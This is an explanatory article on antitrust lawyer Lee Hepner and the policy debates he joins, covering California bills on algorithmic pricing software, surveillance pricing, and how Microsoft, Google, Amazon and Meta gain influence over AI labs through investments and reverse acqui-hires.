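# Lee Hepner on AI monopoly power, antitrust and Big Tech's control of AI

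## Who Lee Hepner is and the law behind the arguments

Lee Hepner is a California antitrust lawyer and senior legal counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Antitrust law covers agreements, mergers and conduct that unlawfully restrict competition. Hepner has worked on ticketing, airlines, employment contracts and rental housing, and has testified in California on software that recommends prices to competing sellers. Antitrust law is also at issue in a newer dispute over whether Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other large technology companies are gaining control of the companies that build advanced AI.

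### From San Francisco City Hall to national antitrust policy

Hepner started out as a civil litigator representing plaintiffs in labor and First Amendment cases, according to Legal Talk Network's profile, *Lee Hepner*. He then spent about a decade on policy work, in and out of government.

On June 10, 2014, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 11 to 0 for a slate that gave Hepner a seat on the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force reserved for someone experienced in consumer advocacy (*Appointments, Sunshine Ordinance Task Force*). The task force monitors compliance with the city's law on open meetings and public records. At the time, it was coming out of a long dispute with the supervisors. Rodriguez (2014), in *New appointments to Sunshine Ordinance Task Force may help government watchdogs*, traced the dispute to 2011, when the task force found that the Board had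 broken the ordinance over a housing redevelopment. An impasse over appointments lasted more than two years. The Sunshine Ordinance Task Force's *Minutes* (2015) list Hepner as a member in October 2015, and his term ran to April 2016.

By 2018 Hepner was a legislative aide to Supervisor Aaron Peskin and was at odds with some of the city's transparency advocates. Peskin was the chief sponsor of Proposition B, a "Privacy First" amendment to the city charter. It set guidelines for later ordinances that would stop city contractors and licensed businesses from passing customers' personal data to companies that mine it for profit. A separate clause let the Board amend voter-approved ordinances on privacy, open meetings and public records, which ordinarily only voters can do.

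Peskin and Hepner defended the clause by arguing that the Board could only strengthen the Sunshine Ordinance, because any amendment had to be "not inconsistent" with the voters' intent. Knee (2018), in *Protect ‘sunshine’ laws*, replied that the provision does not contain the word "strengthen". He added that the city attorney, who defends officials accused of breaking the ordinance, would decide what counted as consistent, and that a hostile Board could pack the task force. Richard Knee, a journalist and former task force member, disclosed that he belonged to two of the organisations that opposed the measure.

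Knee also wrote in *Hands off SF's Sunshine Ordinance* that advocates had asked Peskin and Hepner for a narrow ballot measure to let a journalists' society take over one vacant nominating role. According to Knee, Hepner told them that such a small change was not worth the time and money, and that he was helping to craft a "more elegant" approach, but did not tell them that this approach was going into the charter amendment. Hepner later conceded to the activists that he should have kept them better informed.

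Supporters found the suspicion far-fetched. Media Alliance argued in *Why San Franciscans Should Support Proposition B (Privacy First)* that an official plotting to gut the ordinance would be unlikely to write a duty to respect the voters' original intent into the charter. The measure passed that November with 57 percent of the vote, according to San Francisco Public Press' *S.F. Voters Want Tough Data Privacy Rules but Obstacles Loom*. The charter text published by American Legal Publishing permits any amendment "not inconsistent with the purpose or intent" of the voters' ordinance. This does limit amendments, but less strictly than Hepner described, because an amendment can preserve the ordinance's purpose without strengthening it.

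Peskin's office then took on surveillance. An ordinance that Peskin introduced in January 2019 made it illegal for any city department to use facial recognition, and required the supervisors' approval before agencies bought other surveillance tools, such as license plate readers. Hepner appears in Police Magazine's *San Francisco Could Ban Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2019) as the aide explaining that the office had written some of the police department's requests into the draft. The Board passed the ordinance that May, which made San Francisco the first American city to prohibit government use of face surveillance, according to ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The victory eroded. Proposition E of March 2024 stripped away the law's guardrails, in the judgement of 48 Hills' *What happened to SF’s privacy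 culture?*

CalMatters' *Lee Hepner*, an entry in a database of California legislative hearings, identifies him as an advocate from 2023 and lists seven appearances in 2025. Two concerned AB 692, which became law that October and bars many employment contract terms that require workers to pay their employer if they leave. The other five concerned AB 325 and SB 52, two bills on pricing software.

Hepner's connection with Peskin continued after the job ended. In 2024 Peskin, by then president of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, proposed a ban on rent-setting software. The Board's *President Aaron Peskin Introduces First In Nation Local Ban* included a statement of support from Hepner, who was now speaking for the American Economic Liberties Project.

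Hepner's national work covers older industries. In January 2024 the organisation published a paper, written with Hepner, that called for breaking up Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster. The Justice Department and 30 state and district attorneys general filed an antitrust suit against the company that May, and Hepner discussed the case on a Legal Talk Network podcast a month later. ProMarket's *Lee Hepner* summarises a reply about airline deregulation that Hepner and William J. McGee wrote to the economist Clifford Winston. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, and Winston wanted to deregulate further. Hepner and McGee argued that returning to regulation would produce better results for travelers.

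### What the American Economic Liberties Project means by concentrated power

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Competition at a Crossroads*, published in October 2024, compares the antitrust records of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration and sets out the group's outlook. It uses "concentrated power" to mean that a few companies dominate a sector and can dictate terms to everyone who deals with them. Customers pay more for worse products. Suppliers and workers lose bargaining power, and some employers forbid staff to change jobs or start a business. Supply chains come to depend on a single company, so one failure causes a shortage, as happened with baby formula. Monopoly profits pay for lobbying, and elected officials grow less responsive to voters. The group attributes all this to policy choices since the 1970s, not to an inevitable economic process.

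Its headline finding is that 75 percent of American industries became more concentrated between 2000 and 2015. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the industries in national statistics rarely match the markets where people shop. If a national pharmacy chain opens a store in a town with only one pharmacy, the industry may become more concentrated nationally even though the town's residents have gained a choice.

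The group's proposed remedies include breaking up and regulating dominant corporations, undoing past mergers and reviving legal tools that enforcers had stopped using. It credits the Trump administration with opening the cases against Google and Facebook, but ranks the Biden administration well ahead because it took four times as many billion-dollar merger challenges to trial and filed two and a half times as many monopolization claims. Those figures measure effort, while the success of the cases depends on what the statutes require a plaintiff to prove.

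### Three legal tools

Federal antitrust law rests on the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private parties who win damages recover three times their losses.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff has to prove both the agreement and its unreasonable effect on competition. When competitors fix prices or divide up customers, courts treat the agreement as unlawful in itself, without asking whether the price was fair. For most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the rule of reason. Two gas station owners who watch each other's signs and end up charging the same price break no law, because they have made no agreement, but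 they would break it if they phoned each other to settle the price.

California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, prohibits much of the same conduct. It too applies to combinations of two or more parties, and the California Supreme Court held in 1988 that it does not cover mergers.

Hepner told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that landlords who ought to compete instead adopt the recommendations of a third party's rent software, "and the effect of that is an old-fashioned price-fixing scheme." A plaintiff has to prove more than that effect, because Section 1 prohibits agreements, and high rents alone do not prove that landlords made one.

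Mergers fall under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits buying another company's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The words "may be" mean that enforcers have to predict a merger's effect. They first define the market, which is the products and places among which customers can realistically switch. They then estimate how concentrated it is, usually by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Four phone companies with 25 percent each give a total of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the total becomes 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. In their 2023 guidelines, the two federal agencies presume harm when a merger raises the total by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. This merger would raise it by 1,250 points, so they would presume it harmful. The companies can still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing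 that new competitors will enter.

T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint is a real example of such a deal. It cut the number of national wireless carriers from four to three, and the American Economic Liberties Project faults the Federal Communications Commission for approving it. A group of states sued to stop the purchase, but a federal judge ruled against them in 2020, unconvinced that Sprint could have remained a strong competitor on its own.

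Enforcers can make such forecasts before a deal closes because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to large deals to notify both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. An agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents. In 2025 the basic threshold for notification was a deal worth $126.4 million. The duty to notify covers acquisitions of shares, assets and certain other interests, so it depends on a deal's legal form as well as its price. The government may still sue years after a deal clears.

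Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolization and can apply to one company acting alone. The plaintiff must show that the company holds monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting rivals out. Being large or winning customers with a better product is legal. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had violated Section 2 in internet search. Handling roughly nine in ten searches was legal in itself, but Google had paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers, which closed off the main routes by which a rival could reach users.

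The American Economic Liberties Project calls that the first successful monopolization suit in two decades. The FTC lost the companion case against Facebook, now Meta. It had asked the court to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that it had failed to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. *Competition at a Crossroads* counts suits filed, so its count does not distinguish the win from the loss.

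### What antitrust is for

Lawyers disagree about which harms should count under these statutes. Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly applied the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on buyers, chiefly on prices and output but also on quality and innovation. Its best-known advocate was Robert Bork, a leading figure in the Chicago School of economists and lawyers and author of *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

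Before that, courts worked from what economists call the structure-conduct-performance paradigm, the expectation that large companies in concentrated markets will tend to exploit their position. On this view, the law should make it harder for them to buy rivals or coerce trading partners, without waiting for proof that prices had risen. The American Economic Liberties Project wants to revive that approach. It argues that Congress passed the antitrust laws to disperse power, and that the Chicago School replaced that aim with speculative models of future prices. A price test can miss dependence, because a merchant who can reach customers only through one platform may have to accept whatever terms it sets, even while shoppers enjoy low prices.

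Defenders of the consumer welfare standard criticize the older approach by pointing to *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 merger case in which the Supreme Court accepted that protecting small, locally owned businesses might sometimes mean higher prices. Bork thought the law was then harming the people it should serve. Defenders add that a court can estimate a price effect, but nobody has a method for weighing a price cut against a loss of local ownership or a gain in political influence. They argue that a judge who must weigh all three has few constraints, and that a company cannot know in advance what is legal. They consider laws on lobbying and campaign finance a better way to address corporate political power.

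The evidence in *Competition at a Crossroads* settles less of this than the group suggests. The paper cites retrospective studies in which prices rose after nearly 95 percent of the unchallenged mergers that left six or fewer significant competitors. Researchers tend to study mergers that already looked suspicious, so the rate for all such mergers is probably lower. Even at face value, the figure shows that enforcers were too lenient by the price test. That is a reason to apply the test more strictly, but it does not by itself justify a different one. The argument for a broader test depends more on the claim about political power, which the group supports with a correlation between the growth of lobbying and the declining responsiveness of policymakers.

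Hepner's statements include arguments from both sides of the debate over the consumer welfare standard. The Live Nation paper he co-wrote counted artists' lost earnings and the erosion of independent venues as harms, along with ticket prices. On rent, Hepner has argued in more conventional terms. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *San Francisco Passes First-in-Nation Municipal Ban on Rent-Fixing Software* (2024), he said that RealPage's software had let corporate landlords "hike rents while restricting supply", and he wanted new housing to bring rents down. Neither statement takes a position on the standard itself, but the rent claim concerns price and output, so a Chicago School economist could test it with data on rents and vacancies.

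## How pricing software can replace competition

Landlords, hotels and grocers have always watched one another's prices. But when competitors give their data to the same pricing software vendor and charge what its program recommends, they can stop competing without speaking to each other. Hepner's argument about rents depends on this mechanism.

Suppose two landlords each own 100 flats in the same neighborhood. At $2,000 a month, each fills every flat and collects $200,000. If both charge $2,200, each lets only 94 flats but collects $206,800. Neither can rely on the other to keep charging that much, though. If one drops the rent to $2,190, that landlord fills all 100 flats and collects $219,000, while the other lets 88 and collects $193,600. The second landlord then has good reason to cut rents too, and the two may bid each other back down toward $2,000.

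Now suppose both landlords send their lease and vacancy data to one vendor. Its software recommends a rent of $2,200 to each of them, and both charge that amount. Neither undercuts the other by asking $2,190, so rents stay 10 percent higher and 12 of the 200 flats stay empty.

The scheme fails if the landlords do not follow the recommendation, and either could still gain $12,200 a month by undercutting the other. It also fails if the vendor designed the software to find the best rent for each client separately, because the software would then recommend the cut to $2,190.

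The best-known case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to managers of large apartment buildings. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases and vacancies, and that the software used that data to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

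The litigation has produced large settlements but no verdict on whether the landlords colluded. In August 2025 Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed with the Justice Department to stop using software that relies on competitors' private data. That October, tenants' lawyers disclosed settlements worth more than $141 million with Greystar and about two dozen other companies. In November the department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The software could no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models only on private data at least a year old. The company would accept a court-appointed monitor but pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing.

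These terms restrict the data that goes into the software, but competing landlords may still use the same program. The main dispute over Hepner's bills in California became whether that shared use is itself the problem.

### Hepner's case for AB 325

Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry wrote the bill AB 325 to adapt California's antitrust law to pricing software. The American Economic Liberties Project co-sponsored the bill, which in California means the group helped develop and promote it, so Hepner testified as an advocate. *Assembly Majority Leader Aguiar-Curry Supports Outlawing AI Price Fixing* (2025), from Aguiar-Curry's office, quotes Hepner as saying that illegal cartels had "flourished under a loophole in existing law".

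When Assemblymember Cottie Petrie-Norris questioned him on May 1, Hepner agreed that collusion through software was already illegal, but said it was difficult to prove. At the first hearing, on April 8, he had quoted a 1993 California appeal ruling that conspirators rarely make price-fixing agreements in the open. Courts therefore infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, according to Hepner's testimony in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). A company might give confidential data to a third party, which an independent business would normally have no reason to do, or adopt a tool's recommendations knowing that its competitors were doing the same. Lawyers call such evidence a "plus factor", and Hepner wanted to write one into the statute.

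The May version of the bill would have prohibited companies from using a common pricing algorithm if they knew or should have known that others used it for the same or similar products, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Whitney Prout of the California Apartment Association objected that this would outlaw ordinary software even when nobody had made an agreement or shared private data. Prout compared it to "banning calculators because someone might use one to cheat" and warned that it might apply to an Etsy seller who asked ChatGPT for help with prices.

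Hepner's replies in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) were hard to reconcile. He told Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin that when two competitors set prices with the same tool, "they act as one". When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked whether this held even if all the data was public, Hepner said yes, as long as the software processed the same data in the same way and performed the same function. But he added that businesses that set their own revenue or occupancy targets were not using the same tool. Prout had just explained that commercial rent software commonly takes each landlord's goals as an input, so on this reading the bill might not have covered much of the software that Hepner wanted it to cover.

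Patterson raised the simpler case of an app he used to find cheap gas, and wondered whether station owners who set their prices by it would be colluding. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, found that hard to say. Hepner answered more firmly that an app that lists prices is market research, while the bill concerned tools that set or recommend prices. Patterson thought the distinction was too fine for a small business owner and did not support the bill.

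Prout and Assemblymember Steve Bennett both proposed limiting the bill to private data. Hepner resisted because competitors can also collude with public information. Gas station owners do this when they agree on their posted prices by phone, but the agreement is what breaks the law, and opponents complained that the bill treated subscribing to the same software as an agreement.

Hepner also overstated the evidence. He told Petrie-Norris that collusion was happening "in every single industry that you look at" and suggested searching the internet for proof. A search can show that vendors sell pricing software in many industries, but not that their customers have agreed to fix prices. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio asked why prosecutors did not act if the evidence was so good. Hepner answered that unclear law had discouraged them. Unclear law may explain the shortage of cases, but the shortage could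 equally mean that collusion is less common than Hepner believes.

An early draft of the bill required defendants to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that they did not know others used the algorithm. Aguiar-Curry dropped that requirement, along with a rule that could have made one defendant pay for harm caused by all of them. By the Senate hearing on July 1, liability under the bill depended on agreement and coercion instead of on what users knew.

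Hepner now presented it as a defense of "independent centers of decision making". Senator Roger Niello asked whether companies could use these tools to undercut each other. Doha Mekki, who had recently led the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied that in the evidence she had examined, the algorithms tended to raise prices or restrict output. She added that antitrust law also prohibits conspiracies to lower prices.

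Niello then asked for examples of vendors pressuring businesses. Hepner described lawsuits, without naming the defendants, alleging that users had to appeal before departing from a recommended price and that the vendor might reject up to 75 percent of appeals. Eric Enson, a lawyer for the California Chamber of Commerce, countered in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025) that virtually every program he knew let users set a different price. If he is right, each landlord in the invented example can still ask $2,190. Landlords would lose most of that freedom if they had to appeal and usually lost, but Hepner was describing allegations, not findings.

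Enson also called the word "coercion" vague and wanted the law to cover only competitors who used identical algorithms and inputs. Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the committee, supported the bill that day but shared the concern about its definition. In a letter to senators that July, *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry) Cartwright Act* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce still warned of a chilling effect on useful technology.

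### What the law prohibits

The California Assembly gave AB 325 final approval by 54 votes to 18, according to *California Legislature Passes AB 325 to Crack Down on Corporate Price Fixing* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 6, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm broadly, as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. A shared spreadsheet could qualify. The definition does not distinguish public data from private data, or require the users to enter the same inputs, as Enson had proposed. "Price" includes workers' pay, and "commercial term" includes output and level of service.

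Using such a program remains legal in itself. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement that violates the Cartwright Act, conduct that was already illegal. It also forbids using or distributing one if the person coerces someone else to adopt the price or term it recommends for the same or similar products in California. This second prohibition is the larger change because it does not require an agreement between competitors, but the Legislature did not define "coerces."

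In the invented example, two landlords who subscribe independently and decide for themselves whether to follow each recommendation would violate neither provision. If they promised each other to follow the software, they would violate the first. A vendor that threatened to cut off a landlord for asking $2,190 would probably violate the second. The appeals process Hepner described is a harder case, because a court would have to decide when inconvenience becomes coercion.

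AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must plead in any Cartwright Act complaint, whether or not it involves software. The complaint must allege facts that make an unlawful agreement plausible, but it need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Suppose tenants allege that several landlords gave one vendor their private data, knew the others were doing so, and then raised rents together. The tenants' complaint does not have to rule out the possibility that the landlords raised rents independently because demand was growing. The tenants still have to prove the agreement later.

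This pleading standard may help plaintiffs more than the two prohibitions do. If their complaint survives, they gain access to internal emails and the workings of the software, where Olle expected evidence of collusion to emerge. Assemblymember John Harabedian warned in April that a plausibility standard would also let weak cases through and push innocent companies into huge settlements. The Cartwright Act's triple damages add to the pressure to settle.

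In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds California’s New Statewide Ban on Algorithmic Price Fixing* (2025), Hepner welcomed the law and called the pricing tools "cartel production services". The law is narrower than that description suggests, because it does not adopt the principle he had defended in May, that competitors who set prices with the same tool act as one.

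SB 52, a rental housing bill by Senator Sasha Renée Pérez, came closer to it. CalMatters lists Hepner as a witness on the bill on April 22 and July 1. The April version would have prohibited anyone from offering a rent algorithm with the intent that two or more persons use it in the same or a related market, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Housing rental rates and occupancy levels* (2025). That version required no proof that landlords had agreed on anything. By August the bill covered only algorithms that process private competitor data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 52 (Pérez)* (2025). Prout had sought much the same limit for AB 325. The Senate passed SB 52 by 28 votes to 9, but the bill stalled when that Assembly committee held it on August 29, according to LegiScan's *Housing rental terms* (2025).

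RealPage sued the city of Berkeley in April 2025 and New York State that November, arguing that their broader bans restrict speech. AB 325 is less vulnerable to this argument because it targets agreements and coercion, not the recommendation itself.

Early cases may do little to clarify the new law, AB 325. Hepner (2026), in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, pointed to a suit filed that June against Kalibrate, whose software helps gas stations set fuel prices, but did not say whether the plaintiffs rely on AB 325. They sued in federal court, where federal pleading rules apply even to claims under state law. In August 2025 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, holding that independent purchases of the same product do not by themselves restrain trade. In July 2026 another appeals court wrote, in a case about Atlantic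 City casino-hotels, that algorithms let companies collude "in ways that were inconceivable in 1890", and Hepner called that ruling a landmark.

### When one seller charges different prices

A single company can practice surveillance pricing without colluding with anyone. It uses data about a person or group, such as location or browsing history, to set the price they see, so two customers may pay different amounts for the same thing. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Report on Surveillance Pricing Exposes Harm to Workers and Consumers*, Hepner described the aim as charging people "the highest price they can tolerate".

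In his Senate testimony of August 4, 2026, Hepner treats collusion as a separate but related problem. A small company that cannot match its rivals' customer data has a reason to hand its pricing to an outside service that may also set its competitors' prices.

One of Hepner's examples is a 2022 lawsuit against Target by seven California district attorneys. They alleged that its app raised prices, sometimes by $100, when a customer's phone came within a store's perimeter, because a person already there was less likely to shop elsewhere. Target settled before a court decided whether this was legal. Other examples are more speculative: airlines "may" charge more to travelers on their way to a funeral, and new parents "may" see higher prices for baby thermometers. These examples show what the technology makes possible, but they don't establish Hepner's claim that surveillance pricing is nearly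 ubiquitous in consumer retail.

Hepner wants a general ban on using personal information to set prices, with narrow exceptions. Stores could still advertise discounts for students or veterans, charge for differences in delivery cost, and run loyalty programs that treat all members equally. No state had enacted such a ban when he testified. Colorado's governor had vetoed a bill, and Hepner said Maryland's new law "only purports to address" the practice. He particularly opposes an exemption for "lower prices", because when every customer sees a different price, there is no ordinary price to measure a discount against.

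Defenders of tailored pricing reply that many tailored prices are effectively discounts. The Daily Economy's *‘Surveillance Pricing’ Is Just Pricing* argues that the poorest buyers gain the most and that a ban would raise prices. Hepner argues that when everyone is charged the same price, the most price-sensitive shoppers keep it down for everyone else.

Either can be right, as a second invented example shows. One customer will pay up to $10 for a product and another up to $6. If the product costs the shop $1, a single price of $6 earns a profit of $10 from two sales, while a price of $10 earns $9 from one, so the shop charges $6. With personal prices, the first customer would pay $4 more and the second would still pay $6. If the product costs the shop $4, it earns more with a single price of $10, and the second customer goes without. Personal prices would then let that customer buy for $6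 while the first paid the same as before.

Economic research is similarly mixed. Hepner cites a 2024 paper by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can lose when only some companies can personalize prices, but can gain when all competitors can do so and most potential customers are already buying.

The grocery delivery company Instacart shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell these practices apart. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published a study in which volunteers priced identical baskets at the same stores at the same time. One Safeway basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. The study found no evidence that personal data determined who saw which price. Instacart said its critics had confused price tests with surveillance pricing, and later that month it stopped testing different prices for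 the same item.

Hepner conceded in August that this defense held "a significant kernel of truth", but argued that the method makes no difference to a shopper who pays more than a neighbor. Hepner's proposed ban on using personal data, however, would not cover random price tests. Hepner accepted this limit and called such a ban a starting point.

The study also does not establish that shoppers lost money overall. The volunteers could measure the range of prices for the Safeway basket, from $114.34 to $123.93, but not the single price everyone would have paid without the tests. If that price was the lowest in the range, the tests charged some shoppers up to $9.59 extra, but if it was the highest, they gave some shoppers a discount of up to the same amount.

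## How Big Tech can control AI labs without buying them

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI labs, without buying either. Critics argue that minority stakes, hiring deals and computing contracts can give a large company much of the power of a merger without a merger review. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024), research director Matt Stoller said the companies were "finding ways of exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition". Hepner does not appear to have commented publicly on these deals, so colleagues have made the organisation's case.

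### Money and dependence

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and has put in roughly $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future*. In return, Microsoft received a share of future profits and a license to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI also agreed to run its models on Microsoft's cloud, the data centers Microsoft rents to other companies. A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, and Microsoft had no seat on it.

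On November 17, 2023, that board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It did not need Microsoft's permission, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 95 percent of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman returned that week with a largely new board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

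The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* concluded that Microsoft had never needed to own OpenAI because it already controlled the company through exclusive licenses and computing. The article compared this to Amazon's control of its delivery contractors, whose routes and rates it sets without employing the drivers. It even argued that outright ownership can be preferable because an owner has to answer for what its business does.

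But Microsoft could not stop Altman's dismissal, as a company that controlled OpenAI could have. It had power because it could hire OpenAI's staff and keep them working. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Two disputes in 2025 show that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, could obstruct an important purchase by OpenAI, but that OpenAI's leaders kept some independence. OpenAI had a deal to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, for about $3 billion, but reportedly could not complete it because of conflicts with Microsoft, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Update Q2 2025* (2025). Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders were considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft, according to press reports relayed by NLPC, a campaign group.

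American merger law did not require Microsoft to notify the government of its investment in OpenAI. An investor in an unincorporated business must give notice only if it gains control, which means a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business dissolves. OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company, and Microsoft's reported interest was 49 percent. The government could still have challenged the deal. Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out in GZERO Media's *Governments sniff around Microsoft’s OpenAI deal* that the antitrust laws are not limited to outright mergers.

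European authorities asked more directly who controlled OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 (Jones, 2023). The European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, so EU merger rules did not apply. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the CMA inquiry was still open. Meyer (2024) attributed the decision to regulators' growing scrutiny.

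The CMA decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership as a merger. British law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from de facto control, the power to decide that policy without owning a majority. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. It added that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

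The US FTC studied Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' own cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for labs to switch suppliers and could give investors sensitive information about labs they competed with. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and soon to be chair, dissented in part, stressing in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could drive innovation and growth.

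Suppose a pension fund and a cloud company each offer a lab $10 billion for the same stake, but the cloud company requires the lab to spend $8 billion of the money renting its servers. If those servers cost $4 billion to run, the cloud company makes a $4 billion profit on the rental, so the stake costs it only $6 billion. It can therefore outbid the pension fund, unless the lab would have rented the same servers anyway.

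Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended these partnerships in Fortune (2024) as a way to create competition for companies that do everything themselves. He had a point about Google, which built its own AI research group and bought the lab DeepMind in 2014. Without a rich partner, OpenAI might never have been able to challenge Google. But as Bloomberg Government observes, the companies able to finance AI at this scale already dominate technology markets.

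### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In a reverse acqui-hire, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology, or buys a minority stake, without buying the whole company. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI became the model for many later ones. Inflection, which investors had valued at $4 billion, had built Pi, a chatbot meant to be a kind and supportive companion.

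Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, and put Suleyman in charge of a new consumer AI division. It reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) reports that Inflection's investors got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money. Inflection survived as a legal entity, hired a new chief executive and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

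If Microsoft had bought Inflection for that price, it would have had to notify the authorities and wait. But lawyers generally don't treat hiring a start-up's employees or taking a non-exclusive license as an acquisition that requires notice, because employees are not assets a company can sell and the license leaves the start-up free to use the same technology and license it to others.

Google used the same structure in July 2025, when OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf ran out. It hired Windsurf's chief executive and key researchers and took a non-exclusive license, in a deal that several outlets valued at about $2.4 billion. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Cognition, another AI coding company, then agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf. This deal left more of the company intact than Inflection's did, because Windsurf still had a product, customers and staff that a competitor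 wanted.

A month earlier, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The stake reportedly carried no votes, and the duty to notify covers only voting shares. Scale also supplied Meta's competitors, and Google and OpenAI soon moved to cut back their work with it. They evidently did not want a rival to own nearly half of a supplier that knew what data they were buying. Their quick response suggests that they did not depend heavily on Scale.

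| Deal | Reported price | What the buyer obtained | Likely reason no notice was due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | $650 million | Founders, most staff, non-exclusive license | No shares or exclusive rights changed hands |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, key researchers, non-exclusive license | No shares or exclusive rights changed hands |
| Meta and Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49 percent stake, chief executive | The shares carried no votes |

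A deal that avoids advance notice can still be illegal, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act has no minimum deal size and applies whether or not anyone filed a notice. An article published by the National Association of Attorneys General explores how Section 7 might apply to deals that leave a start-up independent on paper but without the people and technology it needs to compete. Fridman (2026), in *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions*, argues that regulators should treat reverse acqui-hires as asset purchases, which would also bring them under the notification rules.

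The CMA took a similar step in September 2024, when it decided that Inflection's team and know-how together amounted to a business. Microsoft's hiring therefore counted as a merger under British law. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. An American court that accepted the same theory would still need proof of harm to competition.

It would also need a remedy. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, suggests that courts could treat the engineers as the assets sold, or treat the deal as a merger regardless of its form. But it warns that a court cannot, and should not, order people back to their old jobs. A court could cancel a license or fine a company that failed to give required notice. The maximum fine in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $39 million for two years, which is small compared with a $650 million deal.

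In a 2026 letter to the two federal agencies, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal called such deals an apparent tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny. They counted at least three new ones since their first complaint in July 2024, including a license and hiring deal between the chipmaker Nvidia and Groq, a start-up that designs competing chips. They also cited Ferguson's promise as FTC chair in January 2026 to review such deals. Existing rules let the FTC disregard a deal structure that companies adopt to avoid giving notice, but it would have to show that this was their purpose. Companies could point to speed instead, which panelists in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* named as the main business motive because AI develops quickly and depends heavily on talent.

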